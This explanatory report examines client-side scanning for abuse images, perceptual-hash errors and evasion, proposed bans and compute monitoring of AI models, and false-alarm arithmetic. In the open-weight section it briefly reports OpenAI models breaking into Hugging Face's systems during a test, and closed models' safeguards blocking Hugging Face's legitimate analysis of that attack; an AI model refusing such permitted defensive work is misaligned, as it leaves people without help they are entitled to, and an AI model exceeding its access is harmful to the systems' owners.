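Hash functions also make mistakes with pictures nobody has tampered with. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, tested NeuralHash and PhotoDNA on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. They counted pairs of clearly different pictures that matched, and near-identical pictures that did not. For PhotoDNA they tried two matching thresholds that earlier research had recommended.

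| | NeuralHash | PhotoDNA, stricter threshold | PhotoDNA, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of different pictures that matched | 12 | 1 | 32 |
| Near-identical pictures missed | About two-thirds | 24% | 18% |

Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all of their results. Apple had dismissed the 2021 collisions partly because they came from an early version of NeuralHash, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel got very similar false positive results from a version that appeared on Macs in early 2024. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, and Apple has not said what it is for.

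The false matches are rare per comparison, since the collection contains about 20 billion possible pairs. The number of innocent pictures a real scanner would flag depends on the length of its list. Neither function produced a false match in an equally large set of pictures without people. The researchers had no access to abuse images, which may give different results from front-facing portraits of celebrities.

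The share of missed pictures may also look worse than it is, because Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted photographs with very similar poses as near-identical, whereas Apple designed NeuralHash to recognise copies of the same photograph. Still, PhotoDNA's makers set a target of recognising at least 99% of listed images, and missing 18% falls far short of that.

### How far a second check helps

Apple's safeguards against false matches were its threshold of 30 matches, followed by a second hash on its servers and human review. It planned to keep the second hash function secret, so an attacker could have refined an image against NeuralHash on their own device but could not have tested it against the second function.

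Abelson and colleagues were not convinced, citing research by Qingying Hao and others who found that an alteration that fools one perceptual hash is likely to fool many others, and that attackers can train software to beat several at once. But an attacker who fooled both hash functions would still have to get past the reviewer, who would see a low-resolution copy of an innocent picture. Framing someone with doctored pictures would therefore have been difficult under Apple's plan, though swamping the reviewers with false alarms would have been easier.

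The second check does not prevent evasion, because a picture that NeuralHash misses never reaches it. It is also of little use in a scanner that blocks pictures without reporting them, because the phone must send something to a server for a secret check to run there.

Levy and Robinson reply that a scanner is worth having even if some people evade it, and the reports to NCMEC support them. Companies have long searched their servers with hash functions that researchers know how to defeat, and they still find millions of files a year, evidently because many people who share abuse images don't take precautions.

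The reply is weaker when evasion no longer requires expertise. Within days, anonymous users released a tool for making false matches, and somebody could release one for hiding pictures. Such a tool would most help the determined offenders whom the police most want to catch, while everyone else would still have the scanner on their phones. The reply is therefore a good defense of a filter meant to reduce careless sharing, but a poor defense of a ban aimed mainly at the few skilled people who could defeat it.

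### The scientists' open letters

In September 2025 nearly 500 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter to EU lawmakers against Denmark's proposal for compulsory scanning, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. Denmark had narrowed its draft to images and web addresses, leaving out text and audio, but the signatories still objected that scanning on the device undermines end-to-end encryption "regardless of its technical implementation" (quoted in Patrick Breyer's *‘Danger to Democracy’*). They also wrote that no machine-learning algorithm could find new abuse images without making many errors.

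After Denmark withdrew the compulsory part of the Chat Control proposal, a group of European academics wrote again. TechRadar's *Chat Control "brings high risks to society" say privacy experts* (2025) quotes them as saying that the voluntary version still brought high risks "without clear benefits for children".

The latest letter appeared as governments prepared for the December 2026 negotiations. By 1 December, 594 scientists and security researchers had signed it, all with a relevant doctorate or equivalent standing (The Brussels Times, *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*, 2026). A day later, the number had passed 650 (Alvy, *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros*, 2026). The signatories urge the EU to reject proposals that could allow indiscriminate scanning of private communications. They argue that the technology for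 detecting abuse images and grooming is unreliable, and that false alarms would expose the private information of millions of people to authorities and technology companies.

The claim about reliability is more convincing for grooming and new images, which require classifiers, than for known images. Experiments show that perceptual hashes are easy to fool, but false matches between ordinary pictures are rare per comparison. Some signatories also did the research. Bart Preneel, for example, signed the 2025 letter and co-wrote both recent studies of PhotoDNA. That is a reason to look for independent confirmation, which Apple has provided for the NeuralHash results.

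The number of signatures shows broad opposition among specialists, but it doesn't settle whether the benefits to children justify the risks, which is partly a question of values. The signatories' expertise matters more on the technical claims, where supporters of scanning have published much less evidence.

### Which objections depend on images

Much of the experimental evidence concerns the need to recognise copies that look the same but differ as files, a problem specific to pictures and other media. A scanner looking for exact copies of a program could use a cryptographic hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make an innocent file match a given hash from a modern cryptographic function, so framing people with doctored files would not be a serious worry. Evasion would be a greater worry, because changing a single bit of the file prevents a match.

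Abuse images are also a large part of why the list is secret. Curators can't publish the pictures, and even the fingerprints can reveal what the pictures show. Abelson and colleagues cite a demonstration that someone could turn a PhotoDNA fingerprint into a tiny grey thumbnail, sometimes clear enough to identify a person. The public therefore can't check what is on the list. But a government that banned particular programs could publish their names and fingerprints, and anyone with a copy of a program could check its entry.

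The objections to the scanning software itself apply whatever it looks for. A scanner for banned programs could have flaws like Green Dam's, its update server could be attacked, and it would search the devices of people nobody suspected. It might also need to search more of the device than Apple's scanner, since Apple proposed to check only photographs on their way to iCloud, but a banned file could be anywhere on a disk. Software that can fingerprint every file on a computer could find a leaked government document as easily as a banned program.

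Abelson and colleagues accept some narrow forms of automatic enforcement. One of their examples of a well-limited system is the software in scanners and copiers that stops people from copying banknotes. It runs on the owner's machine and overrides the owner's wishes, but it checks only what somebody tries to copy and has one purpose. Banknote designs also rarely change, so the software seldom needs updates. Scanning software whose targets changed every month would need frequent updates from someone the device's owner has to trust, which brings back the risks of a hijacked update or a target list that grows beyond its original purpose.

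## Views on extending inspection to AI models and training

The British Parliament has made it an offence to possess an AI model made or adapted to produce child abuse images, a ban that a scanner on personal devices could be used to enforce. People who want wider restrictions disagree about whether to enforce them against companies that host models, owners of large computing centres, or everyone with a computer. None of the proposals described here would scan personal devices for AI models, so extending client-side scanning to AI is an inference from related proposals.

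### Models that are illegal to possess

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers any "thing" made or adapted to create child abuse images or help create them. A thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", so a file of model weights counts. Making, adapting, possessing or supplying one carries up to five years in prison. The government announced the offence in February 2025, making Britain the first country to introduce one of this kind, according to a Reuters report relayed in the IWF's *UK makes use of AI tools to create child abuse material* (2025).

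According to its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government wanted a new law because existing law banned the abuse images that AI models produce but not the models themselves. Offenders fine-tune ordinary image models on abuse images, or on pictures of one particular child, and some sell the results. The IWF found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

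The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the model for, not on what it can do. A general image model is not covered merely because someone could misuse it to produce abuse images, and the government says it is not targeting AI developers. This would complicate automatic detection, because two models might be able to produce much the same pictures while only one is illegal. Somebody would have to investigate each model's history before adding it to a blocklist.

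A person who received the model unasked has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person who did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect also has a defence. The accused must prove either defence. A scanner's warning about a match would largely remove the second defence for anyone who then kept the file, because it would give them cause to suspect. Other defences cover crime prevention and investigation, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom. Internet companies that unknowingly store such a model are not liable if they promptly remove it once they find out, and ministers can authorise organisations to hold these models for safety testing.

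Section 72 was still not in force in late August 2026. A minister chooses the date it takes effect. The government brought more of the act into force in October, so the offence may now be in force.

The same act supports a device scanner that looks for abuse images, not models. If a border officer reasonably suspects that a traveller's phone or laptop holds them, the officer can require the traveller to unlock it for a scan. According to the factsheet, the scan takes about 15 seconds and compares the device's contents with a police database of known abuse material. The officer gets an alert if anything matches but does not see the picture. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70% yielded useful intelligence, about a third of it relevant to child protection. Those travellers were probably not a random sample, so the figures are weak evidence of what scanning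 everybody would find.

The border scan is the nearest thing in British law to inspecting a personal device for a banned model. Adding the fingerprints of known illegal models to its database would be a small change, although the scan would find only copies that matched them. But unlike a scanner on every device, the border power is limited to people under suspicion.

The government did not treat every harmful AI tool this way. In February 2026 it proposed a separate offence for tools that make fake intimate pictures of people. A memorandum by the Home Office and Ministry of Justice lists making, adapting, supplying and offering to supply such a tool, but not possessing one. The authorities can enforce a ban on supply against websites and sellers, but a ban on possession gives them a reason to look at what people keep on their own machines.

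### Banning dangerous models and accepting some leaks

The American debate concerns much more widely used models. In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open-weight model, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China. Press reports pointed out that under the bill, a person who downloaded DeepSeek's weights might face up to 20 years in prison. Other bills dealt only with government devices, which the government can inspect as any employer can inspect its own.

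The argument returned in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), independent testers ranked it among the three best models in the world. Within days, the news site Axios reported that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on leading Chinese models, citing cybersecurity. White House officials also accused Moonshot of large-scale *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) from American models.

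According to the summary of the Axios report in Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, officials had several measures in mind. They could put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts what listed companies can buy from the United States. They had considered an official warning against using Chinese models, and had drafted an order making American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they hosted. Sources close to the administration thought that government purchasing rules and public pressure might persuade companies to drop the models without a formal ban. These measures are aimed at companies and do not require inspecting home computers.

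David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, objected that the leading American laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Uren also opposes an outright ban, and gives an example of what a ban would take away. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company.

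MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, makes the best-developed case for a ban in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He thinks banning open-weight models as a class would be "a terrible idea", but he wants them to go through the same safety reviews as closed models and wants the government to ban any model that fails. The administration's voluntary review programme apparently left open-weight models out.

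One objection is that safety reviews of open models are pointless because users can strip out the safeguards, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards on closed models, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. This reply is only partly convincing, because the provider of a closed model can still shut down an account or add a filter, whereas nobody can recall an open model.

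Others object that a ban would be unenforceable. MacCarthy answers that gun laws also fail to disarm every criminal and still make the public safer. He argues that people who wanted a banned model would have to get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on rented servers, and that American law can reach both kinds of provider. In his view, a ban would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary businesses would not look for them. He proposes cooperating with China on models held abroad.

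He is probably right about ordinary businesses and about models too large to run without rented servers, but his argument is weaker for smaller models. Tom's Hardware notes that people also share weights through torrents, which pass files directly between users' computers. Companies also fine-tune, compress and combine models until it is hard to define when a Chinese model has become a new one. Guns are a poor comparison here because, unlike model weights, they cannot be copied for free.

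How much the leaks matter depends on the purpose of the ban. If the government wants American companies to stop relying on Chinese software, it hardly matters that some hobbyists keep their copies. If it wants to stop anyone from using a model to attack a power grid or make a virus, a single copy in the wrong hands could defeat that purpose. MacCarthy mentions that governments also ban child abuse images despite imperfect enforcement. That precedent is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes enforcement would stop at companies, because demands for scanning on phones arose from dissatisfaction with what companies could find.

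Chinese export controls may also limit access to new open-weight models without inspection of anyone's computer. Uren cites reports that Beijing is considering such controls, and expects the supply of highly capable open-weight models to shrink. The controls would not affect models already in circulation.

### Monitoring large clusters

Other proposals would restrict training powerful models rather than possessing them. Only a few companies make the specialised chips needed for training, and data centres full of them are hard to hide. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 plan for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs relied on monitoring those chips and was explicitly designed not to restrict consumer devices.

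The most detailed version is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building superhuman AI. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would be allowed under supervision. Owners would have to keep chip clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard data-centre chip, in monitored facilities.

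These numbers explain why the treaty can mostly ignore home computers. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision normally used for training, and a top gaming card performs perhaps 2 × 10¹⁴. Dividing each limit by the speed of the hardware gives the shortest possible time to reach it:

| Hardware | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
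| One top gaming card | About 1.6 years | About 160 years |
| 16 H100s | About a week | About 2 years |
| 10,000 H100s | About 17 minutes | About 28 hours |

Real training runs rarely reach half of a chip's theoretical speed, so the true times would be at least twice as long. Someone with 16 H100s could still pass the supervision threshold within weeks without owning a cluster that has to be monitored. Reaching the threshold for the outright ban would take years, and by then better chips would probably have made the effort pointless.

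Companies that rent out computing power could do much of the monitoring. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues propose that these companies check who their large customers are and record how much computing power they use. They describe the companies as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers", as quoted by Rahman and Tajdari in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). Like scanning on a server, this monitoring works only while users reach the machine through a company.

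Rahman and Tajdari, of MIRI and the University of Virginia, note that AI governance proposals generally leave out consumer hardware. They tested their own method for detecting training on gaming cards, but only to see whether it worked on different hardware. They assume that when a machine's owner is hiding something, its chips need a hardware-enabled mechanism to stop the owner from switching off or faking the measurements. Ordinary gaming cards lack one that a regulator could rely on.

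Because it leaves home computers alone, a treaty based on computing power would not cover most fine-tuning. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per *token* (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning a model with 26 billion weights on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would therefore take about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. The treaty's limit for further training is more than 600,000 times higher. A person could adapt an image model in the way section 72 forbids without coming near such a limit, so the treaty and the British offence cover almost entirely different activities.

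The exemption might also not last. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were halving the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years. One person could then do it on a few gaming cards, given enough time, if the model fitted in the cards' memory. For this reason, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. If such restrictions failed, governments would have to lower the limits, which would eventually cover equipment that people have at home.

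### The objection from general-purpose computing

Some critics oppose any serious ban on software because they think it leads to inspecting private machines. The best-known version of this argument predates the current AI debate. In a 2011 talk called *The Coming War on General Purpose Computation*, the novelist and digital-rights activist Cory Doctorow argued that nobody knows how to make a computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes. The closest approximation is an ordinary computer with extra software that watches for the forbidden program and blocks it against the owner's wishes. The owner would remove this software if they could, so its makers have to hide it or protect it from the owner, as spyware makers do.

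Doctorow had the fight over music and film copying in mind. In 2005, Sony BMG sold millions of music CDs that installed hidden software on customers' computers to restrict copying. Other people's malware then used the same concealment to hide. Doctorow predicted that, after copyright, other industries and regulators would ask for similar controls as computers spread into cars, radios and medical devices.

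AI models fit the argument well in one respect, because the weights are data and the program that runs them can be very short. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program of about 700 lines that could run a small language model on an ordinary computer. A government could not realistically ban every such program, because any competent programmer could write another. It would have to recognise the weights themselves, or allow computers to run only approved software, as games consoles do.

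Doctorow's claim is too sweeping as a general rule. The banknote check in photocopiers overrides the owner without becoming spyware, and many people like a phone that runs only approved apps, because the restriction also keeps out malware. But phone owners who dislike the restriction can still buy a computer without it. A ban on models could not allow that alternative, since a person would use an unrestricted computer to run a banned model.

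Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, made a related argument about AI in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argues that AI models are general-purpose tools, so developers cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse them. He thinks licensing and surveillance would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to keep the most capable models, and he would prefer to regulate harmful uses. Regulating uses avoids inspecting computers for files, but authorities would act after somebody had started to do harm, which may be too late if the harm is an epidemic.

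The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from a similar premise but is more willing to accept the consequence. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers a hypothetical technology that would let any individual cause mass destruction with easily available materials. Bostrom concludes that preventing disaster might then require almost universal surveillance, and imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. He does not recommend building such a system now, and says it could enable tyranny. The same reasoning could justify a scanner for model weights, which would be far less intrusive than the tag, if a freely downloadable model ever became that dangerous.

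Britain can enforce section 72 through hosting companies and search warrants, without putting a scanner on anybody's phone, so it is an exaggeration to say that governments could enforce a ban on published weights only by inspecting private machines. Routine inspection would mainly catch people who downloaded a model before the ban, run it offline and give nobody a reason to suspect them. It would catch them only if their computers could recognise the model and they had not disabled the scanner.

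## False alarms when everyone is scanned

Routine inspection would mostly cover people who have nothing illegal on their devices. Even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones, because it scans far more innocent items than illegal ones. Whether it does depends on the detection rate (the share of illegal items that it flags), the false positive rate, and the base rate (the share of all scanned items that are illegal).

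### The base-rate calculation

Suppose people send a million pictures and 100 of them show child abuse, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. A detector finds 90% of the abuse pictures and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest. It flags 90 abuse pictures and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only 90 of about 1,090 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. The maker could truthfully advertise that the detector is right about 99.9% of innocent pictures, but a flagged picture would still probably be innocent.

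Call the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f. Then:

share of alarms that are correct = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The top of the fraction covers the illegal items that the detector flags, and the bottom also includes the innocent items it flags. When illegal items are rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so the share of alarms that are false depends on how f compares with b × d. If they are equal, about half the alarms are false.

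WhatsApp users share 4.5 billion pictures a day, according to Jain and colleagues. Nobody knows how many of them show abuse. If one in a million did, there would be 4,500 a day, and a detector that found 90% of them would flag 4,050. The false positive rates below cover the range in Scheffler and Mayer's survey, except for the worst classifiers, which had ten times the rate in the first row.

| False positive rate | Innocent pictures flagged each day | Share of alarms that are correct |
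|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the better classifiers) | 45 million | About 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (the weakest perceptual hashes) | 4.5 million | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 4,500 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 million (a manufacturer's claim) | 45 | 99% |

The share of correct alarms depends heavily on the assumed base rate. In the third row, it would rise to 90% if abuse pictures were ten times as common and fall to 8% if they were ten times as rare. The total number of pictures scanned does not change this share, but it does change how many people a given error rate affects.

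Lord Nash's goal is a false positive rate under 1%. At a 1% rate, a family that takes 2,000 photos a year could expect the scanner to wrongly block about 20 of them. Parents who photograph their children at the beach would probably have more photos blocked than other families.

For a perceptual hash, the false positive rate also depends on the length of the list, because every entry is another chance for an accidental match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found one false match for PhotoDNA at the stricter threshold among about 20 billion pairs of portraits. At that rate, about 1 in 20,000 innocent pictures would match something on a list of a million images, and about 1 in 1,700 would match one of the 12.1 million hashes that NCMEC shares. A single false match is weak evidence, and these estimates are probably too high for ordinary photographs, which seem to cause fewer false matches than portraits.

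### Waiting for several matches

A scanner can wait for several matches before it raises an alarm, as Apple planned to do with its threshold of 30. Assume that the software wrongly matches one innocent photo in a million, and that somebody has 100,000 photos. The expected number of false matches is 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1. If the errors are independent of each other, the chance of exactly k false matches is very close to:

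P(k) = e^(−0.1) × 0.1^k ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Adding these chances from the threshold upwards gives the chance that an innocent person's library reaches it.

| Matches required | Chance for one innocent library | Expected false alarms among a billion such libraries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 95 million |
| 2 | 0.47% | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 0.015% | 155,000 |
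| 30 | About 3 × 10⁻⁶³ | Effectively none |

Apple estimated the chance of falsely flagging a given account at one in a trillion, which is far more cautious than the figure in the last row. If errors were independent, the software could have made more than 50 times as many mistakes and still met Apple's estimate.

Real errors are not independent, though, because people take several shots of the same scene, and if one resembles a listed image, the others probably do too. Suppose a library contains one set of 30 photos so alike that either all of them match or none do. The chance of a false alarm is then at least one in a million, which is a million times Apple's estimate. Among a billion such libraries, about 1,000 would cross the threshold. A designer could reduce this problem by counting repeated matches to the same listed image only once.

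That remedy would not help people whose photos are unusually likely to match many different entries, and there can be a small group of such people even when the average error rate is low. A portrait photographer, for example, might get far more false matches than someone who photographs landscapes. If the photographer's error rate were 100 times the average, the expected number of false matches would be 10, and the chance of reaching the threshold of 30 would be about 1 in 4 million. At 1,000 times the average, the expected number would be 100, and the library would almost certainly reach the threshold.

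A threshold also misses anyone with fewer listed images than it requires. It suits photo libraries better than messages, because a filter meant to stop an abuse picture from being sent has to act on the first match and cannot wait for 30.

### Correct matches that accuse the wrong person

The formula counts only wrong matches, in which the software mistakes an innocent picture for an illegal one. Even when the software recognises a picture correctly, the picture may be lawful, or it may be illegal but on the device of somebody who is not to blame. A better hash function or classifier reduces wrong matches but may not reduce these other two errors.

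Two widely reported cases from 2021 involved lawful pictures. A father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. The phone copied them to Google's cloud storage, and Google flagged them, closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google did not restore the account. Much the same happened to a father in Houston. The photographs were new, so they could not have been on a list of known abuse images, and a classifier must have picked them out. It correctly detected a naked child, but the pictures were lawful because of the reason for taking them, which is hard to tell from the picture alone.

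German crime statistics suggest that the third error, an illegal picture without a blameworthy owner, could be common. In 2025 the police recorded 34,819 suspects in cases involving images of child abuse, according to *Zahlen und Fakten* (2026), a fact sheet from UBSKM, the federal commissioner against child sexual abuse. Of these, 7,481 were children and 7,680 were adolescents, together 44%. The commissioner says that young suspects have often filmed themselves and often forward such pictures without thinking. Children under 14 are below Germany's age of criminal responsibility, so more than a fifth of the suspects could not have been prosecuted.

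Police learned of these suspects in various ways, not only through scanning, but a perfect scanner would find the same pictures on the same children's phones. It would also flag people who received an abuse image without asking for it, or who passed one on in disgust. A match with a child's own picture may be a useful reason to offer help but a bad reason to search the family's home, so whether it counts as an error depends on what happens next.

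### Reports to the German police

Germany publishes unusually detailed figures on what happens to scanning reports. NCMEC forwards reports about people in Germany to the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), the federal criminal police. The yearly total rose from 55,635 in 2020 to 205,728 in 2024, according to a BKA leaflet. Staff check whether a report is relevant under criminal law, identify the responsible local force, and pass the report on.

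Of the 205,728 reports in 2024, 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law and the other 99,375, or 48%, were not, according to a joint press release from the interior ministry, the police and the abuse commissioner (BMI, BKA, UBSKM, 2025). A paper of the German parliament (Bundestag, 2025) lists 89,336 relevant reports for 2023, which was also about half of that year's total.

The proportion has not changed much since. In June 2026 the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC, about half of them not criminal (Meister, 2026, *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*). The BKA had warned that reports would fall drastically if the EU's legal exemption for voluntary scanning lapsed. The exemption lapsed that April, but the numbers fell only slightly, and the BKA said it could see no concrete link with the lapse. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced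 that they would keep scanning on other legal grounds, such as their own terms of service.

Donata Vogtschmidt, a Left Party member of parliament, called the half that were not criminal "false reports" and said they intruded on the intimate privacy of minors in particular. The figures are stronger evidence for her point about privacy than for the word "false". A report may not be criminal under German law because the software made a wrong match, or because it correctly found something that German law allows. American companies follow American rules about what to report, so some reports may concern pictures that are illegal only in the United States. NCMEC also accepts reports from the public, which don't come from scanning.

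For the same reason, the 48% of reports that were unfounded can't be treated as a false positive rate, which is the share of all innocent items scanned that are wrongly reported. The BKA's statistics don't include the total number of innocent items scanned. If companies had scanned 10 billion of them to produce those 99,375 reports, the false positive rate would be about 1 in 100,000. That would be a good result for the software, but many people's private pictures would still have gone to the police.

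More than 100,000 of the reports concerned possible crimes, which explains why the police want them. The BDK, a German detectives' union, says a considerable share of investigations into abuse images begins with reports from companies' detection software, mostly about material in private messages, email and cloud storage. It still rejects mandatory scanning as too great an interference with confidential communication.

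Holger Münch, the BKA's president, said that it forwarded cases to state police authorities only about 16,000 times, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. That is one for every 13 reports, but the other 12 were not necessarily false alarms, because one case may combine several reports and some reports may lack the information needed to identify anyone. Münch said that 75% of leads currently led to a suspect, and expected 95% if internet companies had to keep connection records for three months.

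Report counts are an even weaker measure of guilt. In September 2026, members of the far-right AfD asked the government how many of the 106,353 reports classed as "relevant under criminal law" had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions. Their inquiry, *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum* (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026), also asked whether an officer always checks a hash match by hand before a prosecution. These are the right questions, whatever one thinks of the party, because the classification describes the material and not the person who had it.

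### Known images, new images and grooming

The three targets in the EU's negotiations have very different risks of error. Scanning for known images can have a false positive rate low enough that most alarms are correct, at least if the list of images is not too long and nobody is attacking the hash function.

Detecting new images requires a classifier. The better systems in Scheffler and Mayer's survey wrongly flag 1 in 100 innocent pictures, and at that rate nearly every alarm in the WhatsApp example would be false. A classifier designed for this one job might do much better, but for even half its alarms to be right at the assumed base rate, it would need to wrongly flag fewer than one innocent picture in a million, a rate 10,000 times lower. Makers can always lower the false positive rate by raising the score needed to trigger an alarm, but the classifier would then miss more abuse.

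Grooming is even harder to detect, because a message such as "don't tell your mum" could come from an abuser or from an aunt planning a birthday party. If software classifies each message separately with a false positive rate of 1%, a teenager who sends and receives 100 messages a day would set off about one false alarm daily. A classifier that analyses the whole conversation has more evidence, but it must process far more of what people write to each other.

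How much error is tolerable depends on what the software does with a match. Levy and Robinson propose on-screen warnings for children. If nine in ten of those warnings were mistaken, they might be annoying and occasionally harmful, but no stranger would have read the messages. The same error rate would be indefensible in a system that reported matches to the police.

### What human review can fix

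Defenders of scanning, including Levy and Robinson, reply that people check the matches before anybody gets into trouble. Human review works well after accurate hash matching, but it cannot make up for a detector that flags too many innocent pictures. If reviewers recognise every real abuse picture and correctly dismiss 99% of the false alarms, the base-rate formula gives very different results for the two error rates in the WhatsApp example. With a false positive rate of one in a million, reviewers would cut the 4,500 innocent pictures to 45, and 99% of the remaining alarms would be correct. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, they would cut 4.5 million to 45,000, and only 8% of the remaining alarms would be correct.

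Reviewing the flagged pictures also takes a lot of people. If each picture took 30 seconds, 4.5 million false alarms would take 37,500 hours a day to review, or nearly 4,700 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. At the better classifiers' rate of 1 in 100, it would take about 47,000 reviewers. The BKA handles a tiny fraction of this volume, and heise online reports that its officials are already overwhelmed. Tired or rushed reviewers presumably dismiss fewer than 99% of the false alarms, or dismiss some real abuse as well.

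Sometimes the check seems not to happen. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) reports that in 2026 the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child abuse images because of two lawful YouTube videos. The police had evidently not looked at the videos, and the BKA admitted the mistake only after a journalist asked. The case doesn't show how often such failures occur, or that a scanner caused this one, but it does show that an official accusation doesn't guarantee that somebody has viewed the evidence.

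Even perfect review would harm innocent people's privacy, because a reviewer has to look at a picture to clear the person who has it. The picture may show a naked child in the bath or an adult who sent it to a partner. On an encrypted service, review also requires a readable copy to leave the phone.

Searching fewer people reduces both false alarms and the work. According to Reuter, the German Bar Association argues that any search of private communications should require concrete suspicion, a judge's order and named suspects, and should look only for known abuse material. Its grounds are constitutional, but the arithmetic also supports it. If 1 in 1,000 of the suspects' pictures showed abuse, about 47% of the pictures flagged would show abuse even if the detector had a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, compared with less than 0.1% when it scanned everyone. Limiting the search to known images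 would improve the result further. However, such a search would miss offenders whom nobody suspects.

A scanner that used cryptographic hashes to find only exact copies of banned AI models would almost never make a wrong match. Most mistaken accusations would involve files it had identified correctly. For example, under Britain's ban on models made to produce abuse images, the owner might be an authorised tester or might not know what the file was. Detection would have to be looser to recognise altered copies, or to tell a training run from a video game by a graphics chip's activity, and the base rate would then matter again.

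## Who writes the list, and how it can grow

A scanner that almost never makes a wrong match can still flag the wrong people, because somebody has to decide what goes on its list. For abuse images, a few organisations decide this in private, and the people whose devices would be scanned can't check their decisions.

### Why lists of abuse images are secret

Keeping the list secret protects the children in the pictures and stops offenders from testing which of their files a scanner would catch. Scheffler and Mayer use the term *server privacy* for designs in which users can learn nothing about the list except whether the items they check are on it.

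Server privacy also prevents anyone else from confirming that the list contains only abuse images. In 82 of the papers that Scheffler and Mayer surveyed, users had to rely on the server's promise or on information it held, such as a secret list. About half of those papers mentioned a need for transparency, and only four had a proposal concrete enough to act on.

### The organisations that keep the lists

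NCMEC, the American clearinghouse, is a private non-profit corporation, but the federal government pays for much of its work. In 2016 a US appeals court treated it as part of the government when applying the constitutional rule on searches. By 2024 NCMEC had shared more than 9.8 million hashes with companies and other partners, according to Police1, and by the end of 2025 the total was 12.1 million.

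It is hard to find out how many entries are mistakes. *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end-to-end encrypted communications* (Teague and Cohney, 2024) cites a statement by the Irish police that more than 10% of the images NCMEC sent them in 2020 were not child abuse material. Those images were referrals for the police to investigate, not entries on the list, so the figure is weak evidence about the list's accuracy.

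The IWF, a British charity, gets most of its money from internet companies. It keeps hashes of abuse images and a list of web addresses that British internet providers block.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a database of fingerprints of terrorist material. Member companies add the fingerprints, and each company decides what to do about a match. The database at first covered groups on a United Nations sanctions list. The forum added footage of attacks after a gunman livestreamed the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, and in 2021 it decided to include attackers' manifestos. Each addition was understandable, but the category has no natural boundary, because a clip that is propaganda on one account can be evidence of a war crime on another.

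The planned EU Centre would be a public agency with three databases, covering known abuse images, new ones and grooming. According to a Council of the European Union working paper from 16 February 2026, the Centre would use only material that national authorities or courts had identified as abuse. Parliament wanted a judge to validate each identification, while the governments wanted to accept material from any "competent" authority, which could include the police. The negotiators had put that question on hold.

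They had provisionally agreed that the Centre would record where each entry came from and delete that record when it removed the entry from the database. This limits how much sensitive data the Centre holds, but it could also make it harder to find out who was responsible for a mistaken entry after its removal.

### Lists that reached further than expected

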